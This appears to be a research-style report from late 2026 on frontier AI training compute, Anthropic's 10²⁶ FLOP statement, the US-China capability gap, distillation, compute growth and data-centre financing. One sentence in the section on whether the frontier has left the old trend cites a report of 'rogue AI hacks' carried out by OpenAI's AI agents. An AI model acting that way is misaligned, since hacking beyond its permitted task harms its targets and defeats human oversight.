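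Epoch AI argued that post-training had become a better use of additional compute. Reinforcement learning had started from a small base, so OpenAI could increase it many times over at modest cost. Doing the same with a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have cost more and taken longer, while competitors were releasing new models quickly. OpenAI seems to have started from a smaller model instead. Its prices fit this explanation, since it charged $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5 at release and $1.25 for GPT-5.

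A hypothetical example shows the margin for error. If the smaller model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain and reinforcement learning took the same amount, the total would be 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a third of the 2 × 10²⁶ estimated for GPT-4.5. Reinforcement learning would have to use nearly six times as much compute as pretraining for the two models' totals to be equal.

The pretraining losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 support the first part of the argument. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2's loss was close to GPT-4's and that GPT-4.5's was similar to that of the much later GPT-5.5. GPT-5 therefore didn't need pretraining as strong as GPT-4.5's to surpass that model.

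But the losses don't show how much compute OpenAI used. Epoch AI's conclusion looks more likely than it did in 2025, but OpenAI would have to publish GPT-5's total training compute to settle the question.

Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary, because reinforcement learning could not keep growing so quickly without larger total compute budgets. It thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell steeply in 2026, which could reflect larger runs, better methods or both.

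### Anthropic's figure of 10²⁶ FLOP

In March 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025). At $2 per H100-hour and Llama's efficiency, $30 million would buy about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic gave a compute figure for "most of the Claude models we released this year", including some that advanced the frontier of capability. According to backslashN, Anthropic wrote that these models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP and that "in many cases they used considerably less". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who worked on the 2020 scaling-law paper, made the same statement. The total includes post-training, according to a clarification on Twitter reported by backslashN.

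The word "most" allows for exceptions, which Anthropic has not named. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the Mythos and Fable models probably used more, and perhaps Claude Opus 5.5 did too. He guesses about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5. *Over eight months of progress in two: analyzing the Mythos* cites leaked information that puts Mythos Preview in a new class of models larger than Opus, but found no reliable estimate of its compute. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that Mythos may reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic can't sustain.

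Nesov's earlier estimate for the Opus 4 models shows how far off outside estimates can be. He had assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, which gives 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the 6ND rule. After Anthropic's statement, he lowered these figures to about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a quarter of the first estimate.

Part of the uncertainty comes from numerical precision. Most recent chips perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit operations, and Nesov puts the ratio at 4.4 for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Two runs of 10²⁶ FLOP can therefore need very different amounts of chip time. Nesov previously assumed that Anthropic trained the Opus 4 models in 8-bit precision, but he now thinks it used 16-bit.

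The count for a single model may also omit compute that contributed to it indirectly. Nesov suspects that Claude Opus 4.8 was trained partly using the larger Mythos 5. The usual count for Opus would exclude the compute used to train Mythos 5 and to run the experiments that produced the training recipe.

### Has the frontier left the old trend?

If training compute had grown four- to fivefold a year since GPT-4, the largest models of mid-2026 would have used about 2 to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Most 2026 Claude models used at most a twentieth of that. Even Fable 5 used only about a tenth, if Nesov's guess is right.

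Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year, so a shortage of money for chips doesn't explain the difference. The company could have made its final runs much larger by doing less research or serving fewer customers. ITHome's *Anthropic says most Claude models this year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and says outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. He thinks progress may speed up as AI systems do more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much.

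Anthropic has an interest in appearing efficient, especially around its stock-market listing, and nobody outside the company has published an audit of the figure. But in stating it, Anthropic gave competitors information that developers usually keep secret, and a false claim during a listing would be risky. The figure is more credible than an outsider's estimate based on price or speed.

It is weaker evidence about other companies. xAI appears to have trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, which was on the trend, and Google or OpenAI may have used more since. There is some indirect evidence about OpenAI. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho 2026) reports that the law did not apply to a hack by OpenAI's AI agents. McCandlish attributes this to the law's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. If he is right, the models involved were also below it, but he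 acknowledges that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data.

Forecasters therefore can't safely assume that the most capable model of 2026 used 4 or 5 times the compute of the most capable model of 2025. Those who do may overestimate the newest models' compute and credit it with gains that came from better methods. The trend in the largest runs could still resume. Anthropic has delayed one pretraining run until January 2027, and Nesov guesses that it will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would be a large jump for Anthropic, though below the old trend line.

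### Models above 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed had taken over 10²⁵ FLOP to train, starting with GPT-4. At least seven developers had trained one: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Nvidia. Published figures confirm this for Meta and Nvidia. Nvidia's Nemotron-4, with 340 billion parameters and 9 trillion training tokens, took about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The true number of developers is probably higher, partly because the count is more than a year old.

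Far fewer developers are known to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and most of the evidence is estimates. These put xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 above that level. Anthropic has probably passed it too, since it claimed only that "most" of its models were below it. Google has enough chips for many such runs, but that doesn't show it has done one.

The EU's AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 sets one of 10²⁶. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that laws use such thresholds because regulators can track the chips that large runs need and because compute has roughly predicted capability. Anthropic's figures show that some of the most capable models can fall below the 10²⁶ threshold, and ITHome reports that since June 2026 the company has recommended lowering it to 10²⁵.

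## Does more compute give a lasting lead?

The developers with the most compute have usually built the best models first, and others have usually matched those models within about a year. A lead lasts only if the leader keeps reaching new capabilities before its rivals catch up. American companies have stayed ahead of Chinese developers, which have about a sixteenth as much compute, but by an average of only seven months. The five leading American developers differ much less in compute, and the one with the best public model in late 2026 ranked third in compute a year earlier.

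### More experiments and more customers

If scale drives performance at the frontier, as Mertens and colleagues concluded from their regression, no company or country is likely to keep a lead without superior compute. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* applies the same argument to countries. In the group's scenario, China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028, even though it steals American methods and finished models.

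A larger budget also pays for more research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an informal essay, considers whether developers with a tenth of the compute could compensate by being more inventive. Such developers have a strong reason to save compute, and they lose less when a gamble fails because their training runs are smaller. But richer developers can test more ideas at scale, and they gain more from methods whose advantage grows with compute. They also pay better, with junior research scientists earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI, both rich in compute, produced the modern Transformer-based language model and the first reasoning model.

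More chips also let a developer serve more customers, whose payments buy more chips. In research published by Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Cheryl Wu estimate that in autumn 2026 Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year and OpenAI at $40 billion. The six leading Chinese companies together earned about $11 billion from AI. A shortage of chips may not show up in a single model's test scores, because a company can gather enough chips for one strong model and still have too few for research and customers. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole industry more than any one training run.

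The advantage could grow if AI systems do more of the research, since a developer with more chips can run more copies of its best model. Epoch AI considers this effect small so far but expects it to matter more within a few years.

### Cheaper training helps leaders too

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why falling training costs help the leader as well as the followers. In the paper's model, the price of hardware determines how many operations a budget buys, and the quality of the methods determines how good a model those operations produce. When either improves, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, which the paper calls the access effect. A given budget also buys better performance, which it calls the performance effect.

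The access effect can be large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 in 2021.

Suppose a new capability takes $1 billion of compute, and better methods and cheaper chips together reduce the cost fourfold each year. It then costs $250 million after one year, about $63 million after two and about $1 million after five, so smaller and smaller developers can reproduce it. But a developer that still spends $1 billion at that point has about 1,000 times the effective compute that the capability originally required, and will have moved on to new capabilities if extra performance is still useful.

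The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets the same improvements and that nobody uses anyone else's models. Pilz and colleagues relax these assumptions, and some of the changes help the leader while others hurt it. Leaders have increased their budgets faster than others, from at least $4.6 million for GPT-3 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4. They have also become more secretive. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4's design. But when a developer releases a model's parameters, everyone gets the model's capabilities at once.

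A limit on useful performance would shrink the lead. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so more compute can now barely improve performance on that task. In direct competition, though, such as financial trading or a court case, a small advantage can still win most of the reward. Early leaders may also keep their customers by building models into products that people already use. Pilz and colleagues drew their curves only to illustrate the argument, so estimating the size of the lead requires measurements.

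### Four months or nine?

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, while a closed model's developer keeps them private. Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on the ECI since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and it had widened slightly since October 2025. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points takes about seven months, so the four-month figure may understate the gap.

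Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute tested cyber skills and judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had put the gap at six to ten months.

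Gaps in test scores can make the race look much closer. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports Stanford University's conclusion that China had almost caught up in model performance. According to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models within 6% of American ones on leading benchmarks in June 2026, down from 9% a month earlier. Such gaps shrink as both sides approach the top of a test, even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. The one-month drop also shows how much a single new model can affect the figure.

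By late 2026 the gap appeared to be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It suggests that China's lag could grow to nine months as the United States restricts chip rentals in Asia and American developers make their models harder to copy. However, some of the difference in scores is due to recent changes in the tests that make up the index.

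All these comparisons use released models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models private for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly.

### From a compute ratio to a lead in months

ChinaTalk also reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, of the US lead if compute alone determined it. The top US developers have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese developers rent abroad. IFP calculated from the past relationship between compute and capability that this should give a lead of about 13 months. It estimated that Chinese developers make up about 6.5 months of that through distillation, which leaves a lead close to the one observed.

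A simple formula gives the same 13 months. Suppose effective compute at the frontier grows G-fold a year, and the follower has equally good methods but only a sixteenth of the leader's compute. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after log(16)/log(G) years, which is 13 months if G is 13. That value is plausible, since it results from compute growing a little over fourfold a year and methods improving threefold.

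By the same formula, halving the follower's delay takes a fourfold increase in effective compute, because 4 × 4 = 16. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* similarly likens distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The formula also implies that even losing half their compute would shorten American developers' lead by only about three months.

The 13-month figure depends heavily on the growth rate. If methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025, G is about 27 and the same compute advantage gives a lead of only 10 months. The estimate for distillation is even less certain, because IFP based it on a few experiments, including DeepSeek's. The close match between the predicted and observed leads therefore only weakly supports the calculation. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly estimates, in Hindustan Times'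 *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, that the gap could almost double without distillation.

The ratio of 16 may also change. According to 80,000 Hours, about two-thirds of China's AI compute will come from American chips by the end of 2027, which Chinese companies buy legally, smuggle or rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says that restrictions on chipmaking equipment make large-scale chip production in China more expensive. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the capability gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but it was less sure about the longer run.

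### How capability reaches followers

When outsiders distill a model, they usually train their own model to imitate its answers. Distillation originally meant also training on the probabilities the model gives to every possible token, which outsiders usually can't see.

Imitating answers can still work very well. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples (about 4 billion tokens) from its reasoning model R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. According to Epoch AI, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 28.9%, so a very small model can't gain all of the larger model's ability this way.

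Chinese companies appear to collect far more data than that. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that three of them used about 24,000 accounts to exchange 16 million messages with Claude. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that five companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and a count of messages doesn't show how much a model learned from them. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax, one of the companies accused, could have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1.

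Followers can use distillation to avoid some of the most expensive research. Hindustan Times reports that American developers now devote more than half their compute to techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from 5% in early 2024. A follower can copy some of what the resulting models learned without repeating all the failed attempts. But its own model probably still needs large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of tasks. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for a several-fold gap in compute but not a tenfold one.

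Some observers think distillation gets too much credit for Chinese progress. Chan testified to a US House committee that it doesn't fully explain that progress. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, points out that Western developers buy similar material from human experts, and that China has plenty of experts who could supply it. If so, distillation mainly saves Chinese developers time and money, and losing access to American models would slow them down but not stop them.

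Distillation is also a poor way to overtake a competitor. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he reasoned that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would hardly allow ByteDance to surpass it.

American developers now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect mass copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. Hiding reasoning protects programming skills less well, because customers can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes. If Chinese models fall further behind while these defences are working, that will strengthen the case that distillation matters. But the United States is also restricting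 access to chips, so it will be hard to separate the two effects.

Published methods spread more openly. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, academics used limited public information to build a similar system within seven months. Their system scored 80% in a standard competition, while AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, though Epoch's figure for o1's compute is a guess.

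Copying a method takes time, because the follower has to work out the details and then train a new model, perhaps for three months. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't copy everything they need. Leaders also learn methods from followers. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, notes that Chinese developers have mostly published the details of their models. This helps other Chinese developers improve quickly, but American companies can read the same papers.

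The evidence on staff moving between companies is the thinnest. Pilz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that unpublished improvements spread mainly when employees changed companies. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to smaller developers such as Mistral, but others move in the opposite direction, often for better pay. Neither Pilz and colleagues nor Epoch AI measured how much capability these moves transfer.

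Followers can save money by waiting. ChinaTalk notes that suppliers often sell new datasets and training environments to leading developers at a high price, then sell them more widely for far less some months later.

### Does a compute lead lose its value?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will eventually make a compute lead nearly worthless. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader that starts at $1,000 and increases its spending about 3.6-fold each year. Both use the same kind of data, and both benefit equally from chips that give 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year and methods that become 2.8 times as efficient. Loss falls with effective compute, C, according to

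loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^−0.155

The table works through their assumptions. The last column shows how long ago the leader reached the small developer's current loss.

| Year | Leader's budget | Small developer's loss | Leader's loss | Gap in loss | Small developer's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 | 1.4 years |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 | 2.4 years |
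| 10 | $340 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 | 4.8 years |

The gap in loss between the leader and the small developer is widest after a little over three years. It then shrinks because the leader has already removed most of the loss that can be removed. But the time the small developer needs to catch up to the leader's current loss grows every year. Whether the lead has faded therefore depends on how much the last small reductions in loss matter.

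Gundlach and colleagues give several reasons why the remaining differences in loss between the two developers may matter little. Scores on a test such as MMLU level off as loss falls, so the two developers' scores converge. A task that needs several correct answers in a row extends the leader's advantage but doesn't make it permanent. They also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts better, with a 5% chance of error. Their formula gives about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss, which is 13 tokens in year 3 and 30 in year 10. The number rises, but 30 tokens is only a sentence or two, so the models would still be some way from indistinguishable, although people would need much more text than an ideal observer to tell them apart.

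The assumption that methods improve equally for all developers also favours the small developer. In Gundlach's later experiments with LSTMs and Transformers, the gains from better methods were far smaller at very small scale than at the frontier. Pilz and colleagues add that leaders keep many of their improvements secret.

Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their model, which describes learning to predict a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data change what an AI model learns, so a leader could use its compute to gain skills that the text doesn't contain. A tiny improvement in average loss can also reflect an important skill, such as arithmetic, that affects the prediction of only a few tokens. In competitive settings, a small advantage may decide who wins.

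Their evidence from real models is mixed. The best model priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens came much closer to the best model overall on MMLU-Pro. That shows good models becoming cheaper to use, but the leaders may have trained the cheap models too, so it is weak evidence on whether poorer developers are catching up. When they used parameter count as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap was constant or growing, and they call these data inconclusive. The slightly wider ECI gap between open and closed models in 2026 doesn't suggest convergence either, although the developers of open models have growing budgets, unlike the small developer in the table.

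### The five American developers

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the most compute at the end of 2025, followed by Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Their order by capability in 2026 was different and changed quickly. In July, the top three models on the Artificial Analysis index came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot AI, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 was ahead of every model from Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, all of which could spend far more. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. Later in the year, Tom's Hardware ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta also ahead of the best Chinese model.

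Second Thoughts' opinion piece *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (spring 2026) says that only five companies could spend billions of dollars on a leading model, and that three of them, Meta, xAI and Google, were getting poor value for the money. It attributes this to leadership changes and internal dysfunction at Meta, and to the loss of key staff at xAI. It also says there was no obvious reason to expect Meta ever to produce a leading general-purpose model. That now looks too pessimistic, since Meta had overtaken the best Chinese models by September.

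Meta and SpaceXAI show that a large supply of chips is not enough to take the lead. By outside estimates, xAI's Grok 4 used about five times as much training compute as most Claude models released a year later, but xAI did not take the lead. A company also needs good methods, data and management to turn compute into capable models.

A sample of five companies is too small to show much beyond that. Five companies can be ranked by capability in 120 ways, and five of those rankings either match the ranking by compute exactly or differ only by swapping two neighbours. A match that close would happen by chance about 4% of the time, so even a nearly perfect match would be modest evidence that compute determines capability.

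The differences in compute between these developers are also small compared with the 16-fold gap between the United States and China. OpenAI had 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI and 1.5 times as much as Anthropic. At 13-fold yearly growth in effective compute, those are leads of less than five months and less than two months. Release timing can easily reverse leads that short, and the compute estimates are uncertain enough that the true order may be different.

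Success can also bring a company more compute. Anthropic's models attracted customers, whose payments helped it rent chips from SpaceX in 2026. If the ranking of companies by compute matches their ranking by model quality more closely in a few years, one reason may be that the companies with the best models could afford the most chips.

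## Can compute keep growing at this rate?

OpenAI and Anthropic can outgrow the rest of the industry for a few more years by taking a larger share of the chips, but eventually their growth will depend on how fast the world makes more chips. In late 2026, delays in building data centres and a shortage of chips were holding growth back, and investors had begun to object to the cost. Electric power has so far been less of an obstacle than Epoch AI expected in 2024, when it thought power would be the first limit.

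### How long a growing share can help

Epoch AI considers what happens if OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their combined share would then rise by a third each year. If they start with 20% of the world's AI compute, slightly more than the estimate for the end of 2025, their share after t years is 0.20 × (4/3)^t. It reaches 40% after 2.4 years and 80% after 4.8.

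Small changes in the growth rates make a large difference to these dates.

| Yearly growth, OpenAI and Anthropic | Yearly growth, world | Years to 40% | Years to 80% | Years to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 3-fold | 2.5-fold | 3.8 | 7.6 | 8.8 |

The two companies would probably slow down well before reaching 100%. Google and Meta need many of their chips for search and advertising, and cloud companies have promised much of their capacity to other customers under long contracts. A developer can buy out such a contract, but usually at a high price.

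Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that within a few years the leading developers' compute growth would have to slow to the world's rate, unless the world started adding compute faster. Even with better chips, investment would have to more than double every year for the world's compute to quadruple every year. If investment is $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubles each year, it reaches $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 7% of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI began to speed up the economy dramatically.

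OpenAI's plans imply a slight slowdown. The company expects its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, after growing threefold a year until then. Newer chips do more work per watt, so its compute would still grow more than threefold a year.

### Growth in capacity and spending

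World capacity is now growing more slowly than the threefold rate in Epoch AI's example. Bogaart and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the amount of compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, quarterly additions grew about sixfold.

These figures are for yearly additions, but the total grows at a similar rate. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, including about 13 million that year. If yearly additions keep growing 2.5-fold, the total will reach about 53 million at the end of 2026 (2.7-fold growth) and 137 million at the end of 2027 (2.6-fold growth). The second row of the table is therefore probably a better guide than the first.

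There are some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. Epoch AI suggests they may reflect a lull between generations of chips, because Nvidia recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

Capital investment by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft has grown by roughly 70% a year. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 as a whole, compared with about $250 billion in 2024. Most of this money goes to chips and data centres, though Amazon's total also covers its retail business.

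Forecasts of spending in 2027 are above $1 trillion. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate of $1.16 trillion for the largest data-centre owners. That is about 50% more than the $770 billion that Bogaart and colleagues projected for 2026, so spending would grow more slowly than in recent years. If each dollar buys 30% more compute than the year before, as it has on average, the amount of compute added in 2027 would be only about double the amount added in 2026. If each dollar buys about 60% more, as it did in 2025, the amount added would be about 2.4 times as large.

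Such forecasts have recently been too low. In January 2026, the four companies planned to spend a total of about $640 billion that year, and by October the planned total had risen by at least $80 billion. SpaceX plans an even sharper increase, from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, to expand its Colossus data centres.

### Can the companies pay for it?

The largest technology companies used to pay for data centres out of their profits, but most of them no longer can. Free cash flow is the money a company has left after paying for its operations and investments. The combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Tech giants lose $900 billion in value over AI*, citing the Financial Times. Microsoft's was still positive, at $18.6 billion.

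They have borrowed to make up the difference. LaC News24 reports that the four companies and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and that Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of borrowing in 2027. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta plans to sell $95 billion.

OpenAI and Anthropic have much shorter financial records, so lenders have more reason to worry about being repaid. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic overcame this problem. In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. By August 2026, Epoch AI had traced nearly $50 billion of debt for the project.

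About $34.5 billion of that pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the machines. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, has promised to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

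| Part of the loan | Amount | Broadcom's support | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | Yes | 1 point above US Treasury yields |
| A2 | $24 billion | Yes | 5.75% |
| B | $4.5 billion | No | 8.5% |

Lenders therefore charged 2.75 percentage points more for part B than for part A2. Broadcom's promise accounts for some of the difference, but holders of part B are also repaid last, so the promise alone is worth less than 2.75 points.

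Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 GW of capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack rents them and supplies the space to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack fails to pay. The debt at one site, Lake Mariner, carries 7.75% interest, which suggests that lenders still see substantial risk.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Lenders committed most of this money in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue surged, and accepted part of the risk without a guarantee. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, which arranged the TPU loan, want to finance more than 20 GW of systems the same way by 2028. At the price of the first deal, those systems would cost up to about $700 billion.

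Lenders' support for deals on that scale is much less certain. The guarantees move risk from Anthropic to its suppliers, which have large obligations of their own. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had agreed to $924 billion of future purchases and another $152 billion of leases and similar obligations. The purchases alone equal more than four years of its capital spending at the 2026 rate. If AI revenue disappointed, Anthropic and the companies guaranteeing its debts could get into financial trouble at the same time.

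Investors became more nervous after Epoch AI's study. When the big technology companies reported their results in late October, they lost almost $900 billion of market value. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day, though Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, notes that slower growth in Google's search business also worried investors. Microsoft's shares rose after it reported 48% growth in its Azure cloud business, so investors were not rejecting AI spending altogether, but they seem to have wanted clearer evidence that it would pay off.

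Smaller cloud companies are more exposed to higher interest rates because they depend on borrowing. United Daily News' *Microsoft's capital spending comes in below expectations* (2026) reports fears that debt will become too expensive for them and that some lenders will withdraw. The Information held a panel on financing with executives from three such companies, CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, and describes capital as the main bottleneck. It cites Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. Anthropic's deals are consistent with that figure, with up to $34.5 billion of debt per gigawatt for the machines and about $11 billion for the buildings.

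By a rough calculation, OpenAI would have to nearly quadruple its revenue just to pay for 12 GW of compute. At the end of 2025 it had 1.9 GW of capacity and was paying for compute at a rate of about $24 billion a year. At the same price per gigawatt, 12 GW would cost about $150 billion a year. One estimate put its revenue in autumn 2026 at an annual rate of about $40 billion. OpenAI has grown that quickly before, but it would have to sign the compute contracts long before it knew whether it would do so again.

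Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said it was better to lose customers in the short term than to bankrupt the company by overestimating demand, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026). Anthropic has since made much larger commitments, which UA.News puts at up to $567 billion.

A financial crash would slow construction, but it could also concentrate compute further. *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) compares the AI boom to the railroads and warns that the dominant companies could absorb weaker rivals in a bust unless regulators act first. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have profitable businesses outside AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on AI revenue to meet their commitments.

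### Chips and memory

To make an AI chip, a manufacturer prints circuits on silicon and then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data quickly enough to keep the processor busy. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* identified this packaging step and the memory as the main limits on chip production. Silicon was not a serious constraint, since two million H100s would use only about 5% of the yearly capacity of the production lines that made them at TSMC, the main manufacturer.

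TSMC was expanding its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers (the silicon discs that hold many chips) a month at the end of 2023 to a planned 35,000 a month by the end of 2024. Memory makers had sold nearly all their production until 2026. From plans like these, Epoch AI projected that the number of chips made would grow by 30–100% a year and that new chips would get about 44% faster each year. New compute would then grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. The actual rate of about 2.5-fold is in the upper half of that range.

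Production can also rise suddenly. Broadcom delivered about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. The newer chips were also faster, so the compute delivered doubled to about 2 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Demand has nevertheless grown faster than supply. Emberson and Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the number of tokens the world's chips could generate was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. The two figures are hard to compare, but the behaviour of AI companies suggests a shortage. OpenAI closed its video product, Sora, partly to free up chips, and Anthropic began rationing use during busy weekday hours. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply.

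A chip shortage may occur because customers underestimated how many chips they would need when they placed their orders, so a shortage does not by itself show that manufacturers cannot make more. But if production couldn't respond to higher prices, more money for AI companies would mostly make chips more expensive instead of increasing supply.

Memory may become a tighter limit as developers run more AI agents, which work on long tasks with little supervision. Each agent needs fast memory for the text it is working on, as well as access to the model's parameters. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support between 33 and 171 million agents at once if they used frontier models, or billions if they used efficient open models. How much useful work chips can do therefore depends on memory and on the model, which a count in H100e doesn't measure.

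### Electric power

Power is cheap compared with the chips it runs. In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI put the cost of H100s at about $17,000 per kilowatt of power, while a gas power plant cost $900 to $2,500 per kilowatt, depending on whether it captured its carbon emissions. Paying for new gas plants and their fuel would raise developers' hardware costs by only about 20%. Epoch AI expected the increase to reach 40% by 2030, because the chips bought with each dollar would use more power.

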